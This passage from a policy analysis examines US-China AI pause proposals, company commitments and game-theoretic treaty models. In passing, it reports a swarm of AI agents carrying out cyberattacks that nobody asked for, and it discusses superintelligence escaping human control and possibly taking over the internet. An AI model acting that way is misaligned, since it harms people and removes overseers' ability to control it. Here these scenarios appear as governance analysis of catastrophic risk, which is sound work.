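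Despite these objections to waiting, Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign the full agreement. They therefore add a staged path that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures and moves to more demanding steps as political will grows. This path delays the most demanding steps without binding a government or its successors to take them. By contrast, importers accepted all four steps of the textile agreement, and their dates, when they signed it in 1994.

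### A scenario that delays superintelligence until 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, describes how governments could slow AI down. The group, best known for its earlier scenario *AI 2027*, offers Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did nothing, so they have only a few years to act. Their decisive action delays it until 2040.

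Plan A relies more on a slowdown than on a lasting halt. Under the plan, computing power continues to grow while governments hold back improvements in algorithms. The AI Futures Project sketches a stricter alternative, Plan S, which aims for a longer delay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, considers Plan S a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A.

The scenario sets much of its action in the future without creating a delayed obligation. If the United States and China signed a treaty in 2026 with limits starting in 2029, the governments in office in 2029 would be obliged to apply them. They would be free to refuse a deal that today's leaders had only hoped for. A naive government could easily confuse such a hope with a commitment.

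### Slowing down without stopping

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), an open letter signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that improves AI. The proposal is meant to make slowing down possible, and would not oblige any state to do it. The tools would make a later pause easier to agree on and verify, but only if a later government chose to use them.

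Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the phrase in September. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He called for companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on safety could keep up, but said that this did not mean halting training. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
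2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because companies may not be legally free to coordinate by themselves.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the third step concerns duties between rival states, and it's the least specific. Amodei adds that the steps don't have to happen strictly in order and that some may be much harder than others.

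He also says he did not support slowing down in 2023, when others first proposed it, because researchers could have learned little from the models of that time, which could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. Today's models offer much more to learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Even a government without present bias might wait for this reason, if each month of restraint does more good once researchers have informative models to study.

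Scher and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion because they doubt that anyone will recognize the critical level in time. Amodei's own estimate of the danger leaves little time for a slow treaty, and even the Kigali Amendment took more than two years to enter into force. Alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

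### Waits between generations of models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) gives an early outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The government could also block training it judged too risky.

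Under Amodei's outline, a strong enough new model triggers the wait, which ends after a fixed number of days. A company could try to delay the wait by arguing that its model was not strong enough to count. The halt in the MIRI draft starts when the treaty takes effect and ends when the world has met certain conditions, so members could delay its end by arguing over whether it was safe to resume.

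An event trigger can have the same appeal as a later date. If legislators pass the law before the next much stronger model appears, the wait imposes no burden on the day they vote. But they can't be sure how soon such a model will appear, and other requirements, such as audits, could start earlier. The wait would also recur, so a company that built such a model every six months would spend between a third and a half of the year waiting, although it could continue other research.

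Amodei opposes a general pause. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. An event would trigger this promise, but Anthropic itself would judge whether the event had occurred.

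### What companies have promised

Anthropic has also accepted some immediate restrictions. In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. It has stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger AI. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposes to require by law. Anthropic hopes to formalize such steps over time, but for now it can end them when it likes.

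The White House has encouraged companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei sees a similarity between the accord and his own proposal for embedded evaluators. Neither the accord nor Anthropic's promises give China or any other state a right to demand restraint.

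### What the United States and China have agreed

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Chinese and US officials had discussed AI alongside trade by 21 September 2026. Chinese President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later that week, and the two governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

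*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council as promising it "in November 2026". Both governments thus set a date, but only for a meeting. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

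On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

The incident channel could create a duty that begins when an incident occurs, but its terms remain vague. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government could therefore decide after an incident whether to tell the other side. Even a prompt warning would not oblige either country to stop training the system involved.

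Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but did not discuss what counts as superintelligence. A treaty to prevent superintelligence would need a shared definition, or limits on something easier to measure, such as computing power.

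The next day, Bessent reported that the two sides had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both governments keep to the agreement, the restraint begins immediately. But it covers only how armed forces use AI, so companies and governments remain free to develop stronger systems. A government that already intended to keep officers in charge would give up little by agreeing.

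Neither government appears to have announced a separate round of the AI dialogue in November, so the leaders' meeting may have replaced it. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne also reports that Bessent believes American laboratories must keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. Export controls may slow AI development in China, but they do not commit the United States to slowing its own.

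### When the costs would begin

The table sorts the main proposals and existing commitments by when they would require action, and marks those that governments or companies have already accepted.

| Timing | Between states | Domestic law | Company promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate duty | Proposed: the halt in the draft by Scher and colleagues, once in force. Accepted politically: human involvement in major military actions | Proposed by Amodei: risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators | Accepted: evaluators and a training delay at Anthropic, and the White House accord |
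| Duty from a fixed later date | No duty to pause accepted. *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends action within a few years but binds nobody | None among these proposals | None among these promises |
| Duty triggered by an event | Accepted in outline: a channel for warnings about AI incidents | Proposed by Amodei: a wait after a company builds a much stronger model | Accepted: Anthropic's 14-day wait, and its statement that it would stop if it no longer thought safe development possible |
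| Preparation without a duty to pause | Accepted: the US-China dialogue. Proposed: the first steps of MIRI's staged path, and the tools in the *Pacing the Frontier* letter | None among these proposals | None among these promises |

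## What do the models imply for an AI pause agreed by the United States and China?

The treaty models suggest that the United States and China could form a two-member pact with or without present bias, and that a moderate bias could help them keep it. Models of technology races are less encouraging, because one side might gain a decisive lead before the other could respond. No one appears to have published a model of an AI pause between present-biased states, so this section's applications of the β-δ formula and the treaty models to AI are all inferences.

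### What the symbols would mean for AI

In the pollution model, a state's activity is its emissions. For an AI pause, it would be work on more capable AI.

| Symbol | Meaning for an AI pause |
|---|---|
| Own harm (γ) | Damage that a state's AI development does at home |
| Spillover (ε) | Damage that the same development does in each other state |
| Present bias (β) | Extra weight that today's government gives to immediate costs and benefits (lower β, more weight) |
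| Chance of retaliation (q) | Chance that the other state notices a breach and answers it by resuming development |

Retaliation requires both detection and a willingness to act. If each has a 70 percent chance, q is only 49 percent.

The spillover ratio, ε/γ, depends on which harm a government has in mind. A superintelligent system that escaped human control would endanger every country, so the ratio would be close to 1. Accidents, job losses and many cyberattacks would hurt the country that deployed the AI more than others, so the ratio would be lower. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argues that superintelligence could also help a leader end American democracy, whereas nuclear weapons are of little use in domestic politics. A party that expects to lose office would have good reason to keep such a tool from its successors.

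A government may worry about both shared harm and harm at home. Suppose each unit of AI development does one unit of harm in every country, plus h units at home only. The spillover ratio is 1/(1 + h). With β = 0.7, under the corrected participation formula, a fourth state joins a deep treaty only if the ratio is about 0.17 or less. The formula printed in the 2024 working paper would put this threshold at 0.41. To meet the corrected threshold, the extra harm at home would have to be nearly five times the shared harm. A government that takes loss of control seriously is unlikely to think the difference is that large, so present bias would not raise the treaty model's limit of three members.

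### A pact of two

A pact between the United States and China needs only two members, so the limit on membership does not prevent it. But other states could still develop dangerous AI, so the two powers would have to restrain them by other means, such as controlling the supply of chips.

Compliance depends more on present bias. In Harstad and Kessler's model, a government that breaches the treaty also frees its successors from it. With two members, fully shared harm and δ = 0.9, each member complies if the chance of retaliation is at least the value in the second column below. The last column shows the minimum chance needed if a breach frees only the government that commits it.

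| β | Retaliation needed if a breach frees all successors | Is an even chance enough? | Retaliation needed if successors resume compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | No | 11% |
| 0.9 | 52% | No | 12% |
| 0.8 | 48% | Yes | 14% |
| 0.7 | 45% | Yes | 16% |
| 0.5 | 42% | Yes | 22% |
| 0.3 | 46% | Yes | 37% |
| 0.2 | 60% | No | 56% |

If retaliation is certain, both members comply at every β above 0.11. If the chance of retaliation is only 50%, they comply when β is between about 0.26 and 0.85. A moderate bias helps slightly in that case, but not if later governments would return to the treaty anyway.

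The length of a period also matters. If a period is a four-year term and δ is 0.81, a 50 percent chance of retaliation is not enough at any β, and the chance must be 57 percent for a government with β = 0.7.

A complete halt could be harder to sustain than one would expect from these figures. In the model, members choose the amount of restraint that suits them jointly, which is 2.9 times the business-as-usual amount when β = 0.7. If a halt required four times the business-as-usual amount, the chance of retaliation needed to sustain the agreement would rise from 45 to 92 percent. A slowdown might therefore last longer than a halt, if it reduced the danger enough to be worthwhile.

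### When only one government is biased

The two governments may have different values of β. Harstad and Kessler attribute bias to parties alternating in power. China's Communist Party does not alternate with an opposition, so this cause would produce little bias there, although other causes might. Suppose the United States has β = 0.7 and China has no bias. The table shows three possible bargains when δ = 0.9 and harm is fully shared. It gives each duty as a multiple of business-as-usual restraint.

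| Bargain | American duty | Chinese duty | Chance of Chinese retaliation needed | Chance of American retaliation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest joint gain | 2.9 | 2.0 | 84% | 30% |
| Compromise | 2.4 | 2.0 | 37% | 40% |
| Equal duties | 2.0 | 2.0 | 11% | 56% |

The agreement with the largest joint gain requires more restraint from the United States because its government wants more restraint from its successors. But when the obligations take effect, the United States would avoid a much larger burden by breaking the agreement and would lose less Chinese restraint. If the obligations are equal, China is the more likely of the two to break the agreement. A compromise between these two arrangements is the easiest to sustain, but it still requires more restraint from the country that currently leads in AI, which could make it hard to win support in Washington.

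### Would shared danger restrain a race?

The treaty models leave out the possibility of winning. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous shared danger may not slow a race that has already begun. A simplified version shows why. Let V be the value of deploying advanced AI first, D the cost of a catastrophe to each state, and p the probability of a catastrophe whichever state deploys first. The payoffs are:

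- deploying first: (1 − p)V − pD
- letting the rival deploy first: −pD

The difference is (1 − p)V, which does not include D because a state that waits will face the same danger from its rival. Tan finds that this result does not depend on how patient the players are, so present bias would not change it.

The calculation changes if one state's restraint affects the danger. Suppose both states have stopped, and resuming would create a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The first to resume would gain 0.85V and lose 0.15D, so it would keep to the pact if D were more than 5.7 times V. If its rival were already racing, and joining in raised the risk only from 10 to 15 percent, it would stay out only if D were more than 17 times V. Shared danger therefore deters a state more from breaking a pact than from joining a race, which is a reason to agree early.

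Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also assumes a 15 percent risk from racing and finds four possible situations. If both states think losing control would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear losing control less than losing the race, both race, especially when they are almost level. Between these extremes, each may be willing to pause only if it expects the other to do so, or the leader may pause while the follower tries to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are limited at present but improving as fear of losing control grows.

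Present bias makes a pause harder to sustain when defeat by a rival seems imminent and the harm from misaligned AI seems further off. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the two risks this way. If a government with β = 0.7 expects to gain V now and lose D later by leaving the pact, it will stay only if D is more than 8.1 times V, compared with 5.7 times without present bias. If the gain and the loss both lie in the future, β shrinks them equally and the threshold stays at 5.7.

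*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, questions whether the winner of a race to AGI would gain a decisive advantage. A smaller advantage lowers V and makes a pact easier to keep.

### When retaliation comes too late or is too dangerous

A decisive lead also weakens retaliation. In the treaty model, the other state retaliates one period after a breach, and both then carry on. If the breach has already given one side control, the other may be unable to retaliate. At β = 0.7, the two-member pact needs at least a 45 percent chance of effective retaliation. It would therefore fail if the response were more than 55 percent likely to come too late, even if the other state were certain to notice and respond. This calculation ignores the value of the lead itself, which would make a breach more tempting.

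Retaliation may also be too dangerous to carry out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a leading country and a follower that pause together. If the follower secretly breaks the pause, the leader can resume development, but that restarts a dangerous race. In the paper's most dangerous scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather let the follower go ahead than race, so its threat to resume is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter a breach. After 6.1 months of safety research, racing is safe enough to make the threat credible. Greater fear of losing control makes a government want a pause more, but it also makes its threat to resume less credible.

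A catastrophe could also end the relationship on which retaliation depends. According to Tan, *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and less willing to invest in preventing it. In the treaty model, a 5 percent yearly risk of extinction that remained even during the pause would reduce δ from 0.9 to 0.855. A 50 percent chance of retaliation would then secure compliance only for β between about 0.53 and 0.64, a much narrower range than before.

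### A pause that becomes harder to keep

The temptation to break a pause may grow even if both sides comply. In Gan's model, the two countries stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the leader in secret. Two years later it would need only 5.7 months, because it could run the same research on far more chips. The leader would have less time to discover the breach and respond, so deterring one would require more monitoring.

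Gan asks when that monitoring would cost more than the pause is worth to either country. With illustrative payoffs, both would accept it as long as catching up took at least 6.9 months:

| Conditions | Last month in which the pause is sustainable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
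| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

In this example, monitoring with a 32 percent chance of catching a breach in time is enough to deter one. But a government that tried anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, so states that fear a catastrophe would probably want much stronger assurance.

Present bias could shorten the pause considerably. In Gan's game, governments pay for monitoring at the start of each review period. Suppose all the other payoffs come later, so that a government with β = 0.7 counts only 70 percent of the gain from cooperation against the full cost of monitoring. It would accept the cost only while catching up took at least 9.8 months, which is true until about month 7. Without present bias, the limit would be month 18.9. If the government could commit the money a period ahead, it would discount the cost and the gain equally, and the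 limit would return to month 18.9. Governments should therefore fund inspections several years in advance.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that hidden progress makes restraint harder in a race between two firms. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, a disaster can happen whenever the most capable AI is ahead of safety research, and each firm's profit rises when it advances and falls when its rival does.

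Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 50 percent and lowers its rival's at a rate of 45 percent, while safety advances half as fast as AI can. If disaster arrives at a rate below 2.5 percent a year, the firms cannot sustain joint restraint. If the rate is above 25 percent, perpetual racing is not stable. Between those rates, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

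With disaster and discount rates of 10 percent each, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that restraint can survive if each firm sees the other's progress within 3.8 years. With a discount rate of 20 percent, the limit falls to 2.0 years. Both limits assume ordinary impatience, not present bias, but they show why a government that cares less about the future would need faster verification. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race until disaster strikes if they trust each other's rationality too little.

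### Is relative power the real obstacle?

In the newsletter essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the United States and China can both fear losing control of AI and still fail to agree. The obstacle is relative power, meaning who keeps the lead, who gets access to advanced research, and how the two sides divide the gains. *AI 2040: Plan A* would let Chinese companies catch up, which Washington would resist, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Friedman writes that verification could show whether a state had complied but could not resolve these objections to the terms.

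Rivalry allows equal restraint but makes unequal restraint hard to agree on. Following *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, suppose each state values its own capability minus ψ times its rival's. If both give up x units of progress, each one's position changes by (ψ − 1)x. When ψ = 1, they care only about the gap between them, so an equal sacrifice leaves both positions unchanged, and any reduction in danger is a gain. But if, at the same ψ, the leader gives up six units and the follower three, the leader's position worsens by three. Since the two countries start from different positions, they may also disagree about what counts as equal.

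*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) replies to a related objection, that rivals who distrust each other cannot make a pact. Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. If the signs appeared, both would slow or stop certain kinds of development before anyone built a dangerous system. They would not need to trust each other if each could detect cheating well enough and impose serious consequences for it.

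Wagman's answer concerns compliance, while Friedman's objection is mainly about whether the states would accept the terms. Good verification would help a pact that both sides wanted, but it would not settle who gives up more. Katzke and Futerman (2024) address Friedman's objection more directly in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would risk war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. States that put survival first would then prefer mutual restraint to a race, and the remaining problem would be whether they could trust each other. This argument is persuasive only if leaders believe those dangers outweigh the military advantage.

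Negotiators could offer different start dates to look for evidence of whether present bias or concern about relative power is the bigger obstacle. A present-biased government should find a pause more acceptable if it begins after the next election. A government worried about relative power would object just as strongly to the later date, unless it expected to be in a better position by then. Equal cuts or compensation would ease concerns about relative power, but would not stop a present-biased government from wanting to postpone its own share.

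The two obstacles can also reinforce each other. Friedman warns that a pact must remain acceptable as technology, leadership and relative power change. A new government might resent the immediate burden and the concessions its predecessor made. His recommendations include narrow obligations, reversible concessions, withdrawal periods and domestic laws that can survive a change of leaders.

### Should the pause begin later?

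A later start could win over governments that would refuse an immediate pause, and it would give them time to prepare. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) says the American government could, with little preparation, require domestic companies to slow down. An international pause without preparation might force each country to shut down most of its advanced chips temporarily. With verification equipment in place, data centres could keep serving customers while inspectors checked that nobody was training stronger models.

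A pause may also be more useful if it starts later, because more capable AI could then help with safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one. The AI Futures Project recommends strong limits by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030.

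But the cost of stopping may rise with capability. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in 2026 that investors' expectations for AI supported roughly 40 percent of the American stock market. In the recurring example, a government with β = 0.7 values the measure that costs 10 and yields 14 at 2.19 if it begins next period. If the cost rises by 10 percent a period, that value falls to 1.53. A start in two periods would then be worth 0.76, and the government would refuse a start in three. When a start promised for next period came due, the measure would be worth −1.69 instead of −0.69, so the government would also be more tempted to break its promise.

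Waiting could make the pause less effective. Scher and colleagues warn that some advances in AI would make robust verification impossible. Gan's model implies that the two countries would have less time to respond to each other's breaches if China gained computing power faster than the United States. One weakness the AI Futures Project sees in a pause is that companies could use the time before a known deadline to generate data for later training.

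The burden of complying might also fall on a government that never agreed to the pact. If an American administration signed a pact in 2027 with limits starting in 2029, the administration that took office in January 2029 would inherit those limits, even if it had never wanted the pact.

Signing could also lead a naive government to put off domestic limits, because it expects the pause to happen and may see less need for them in the meantime. The AI Futures Project raises a similar worry about waiting for a capability milestone. The government could change its mind, or AI could pass more dangerous milestones before people agreed that it had reached the first.

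These arguments favour a short delay for states to build verification, combined with modest limits that begin at once. The AI Futures Project's members disagree about whether strong limits should start today, but all of them support trying a moderate slowdown immediately to learn how to manage one. A small immediate obligation is also a useful test of a present-biased government, because the government itself has to bear at least some of the burden.

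### Design choices and their limits

The models imply that the main limits should start soon after the last body that could block the pause has approved it. That body then avoids an immediate burden, and the delay doesn't add years in which the danger can grow. But a government that treats its whole term as the present would want the limits to begin after the next election, and AI could reach a dangerous level before then. States could instead start lighter duties immediately, such as declaring their chips and admitting inspectors, and set an early fixed date for the limits on development.

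Spreading out the cost can make a present-biased government more willing to begin. Suppose it can pay for the measure in two instalments of 5, one now and one next period, and receives the full benefit of 14 a period after that. On the due date, the value is

−5 − 0.665 × 5 + 0.7 × 0.95² × 14 = +0.52

Carrying out the whole measure at once was worth −0.69 to the government, but it prefers to comply when the measure is split into two instalments. When the second instalment falls due, finishing is worth 4.31, so the government completes the measure. This works only if the treaty does not let the government postpone both instalments by a period, because it would value postponement at 1.92 and prefer it to starting now.

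Instalments do not help if each brings its own share of the benefit. An instalment with a cost of 5 and a benefit of 7 is worth −0.35 to the government, so it would refuse both instalments. Spreading out the cost would therefore work better for building a verification system, which is of little use until it is complete, than for a series of small reductions in AI research that each lower the risk a little. Every additional step also gives a later government another chance to stop.

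If limits are gradual, it may be better to reduce the economic cost of each step. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use, for example, 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving 5 percent for research on stronger AI. Companies could keep earning money from existing models, so governments would face less immediate pressure to end the limits.

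A withdrawal notice period that runs past the next election would stop a government from leaving the pause during its own term. But it would not prevent secret development, and no state is likely to keep pausing for years after discovering that its rival has cheated. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted alone. The treaty would therefore need an emergency exit for proven breaches. A government that wanted to leave could misuse this exit by falsely accusing its rival, though an independent body that investigated quickly would reduce this danger.

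Penalties should take effect while the government that broke the pause is still in power. Resuming development is a poor penalty because it works slowly and endangers the country that imposes it. Friedman suggests relaxing export controls on condition that China cooperates. If the United States relaxed its controls on AI chips this way, it could restore them within days of a breach. But this would work less well if China had already stockpiled chips, and China would need an equally fast way to penalize the United States.

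A more drastic penalty would remove the advantage of computing power accumulated during the pause. Kokotajlo wants each side to be able to destroy data centres built after the deal if it collapses, so that neither could race faster than before the deal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging an agreement's stability by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. Being able to destroy the new data centres would make defection less rewarding, and the destruction could be very fast. Friedman objects that such vulnerable data centres would invite sabotage or a first strike, and that a false alarm could lead to their rapid destruction.
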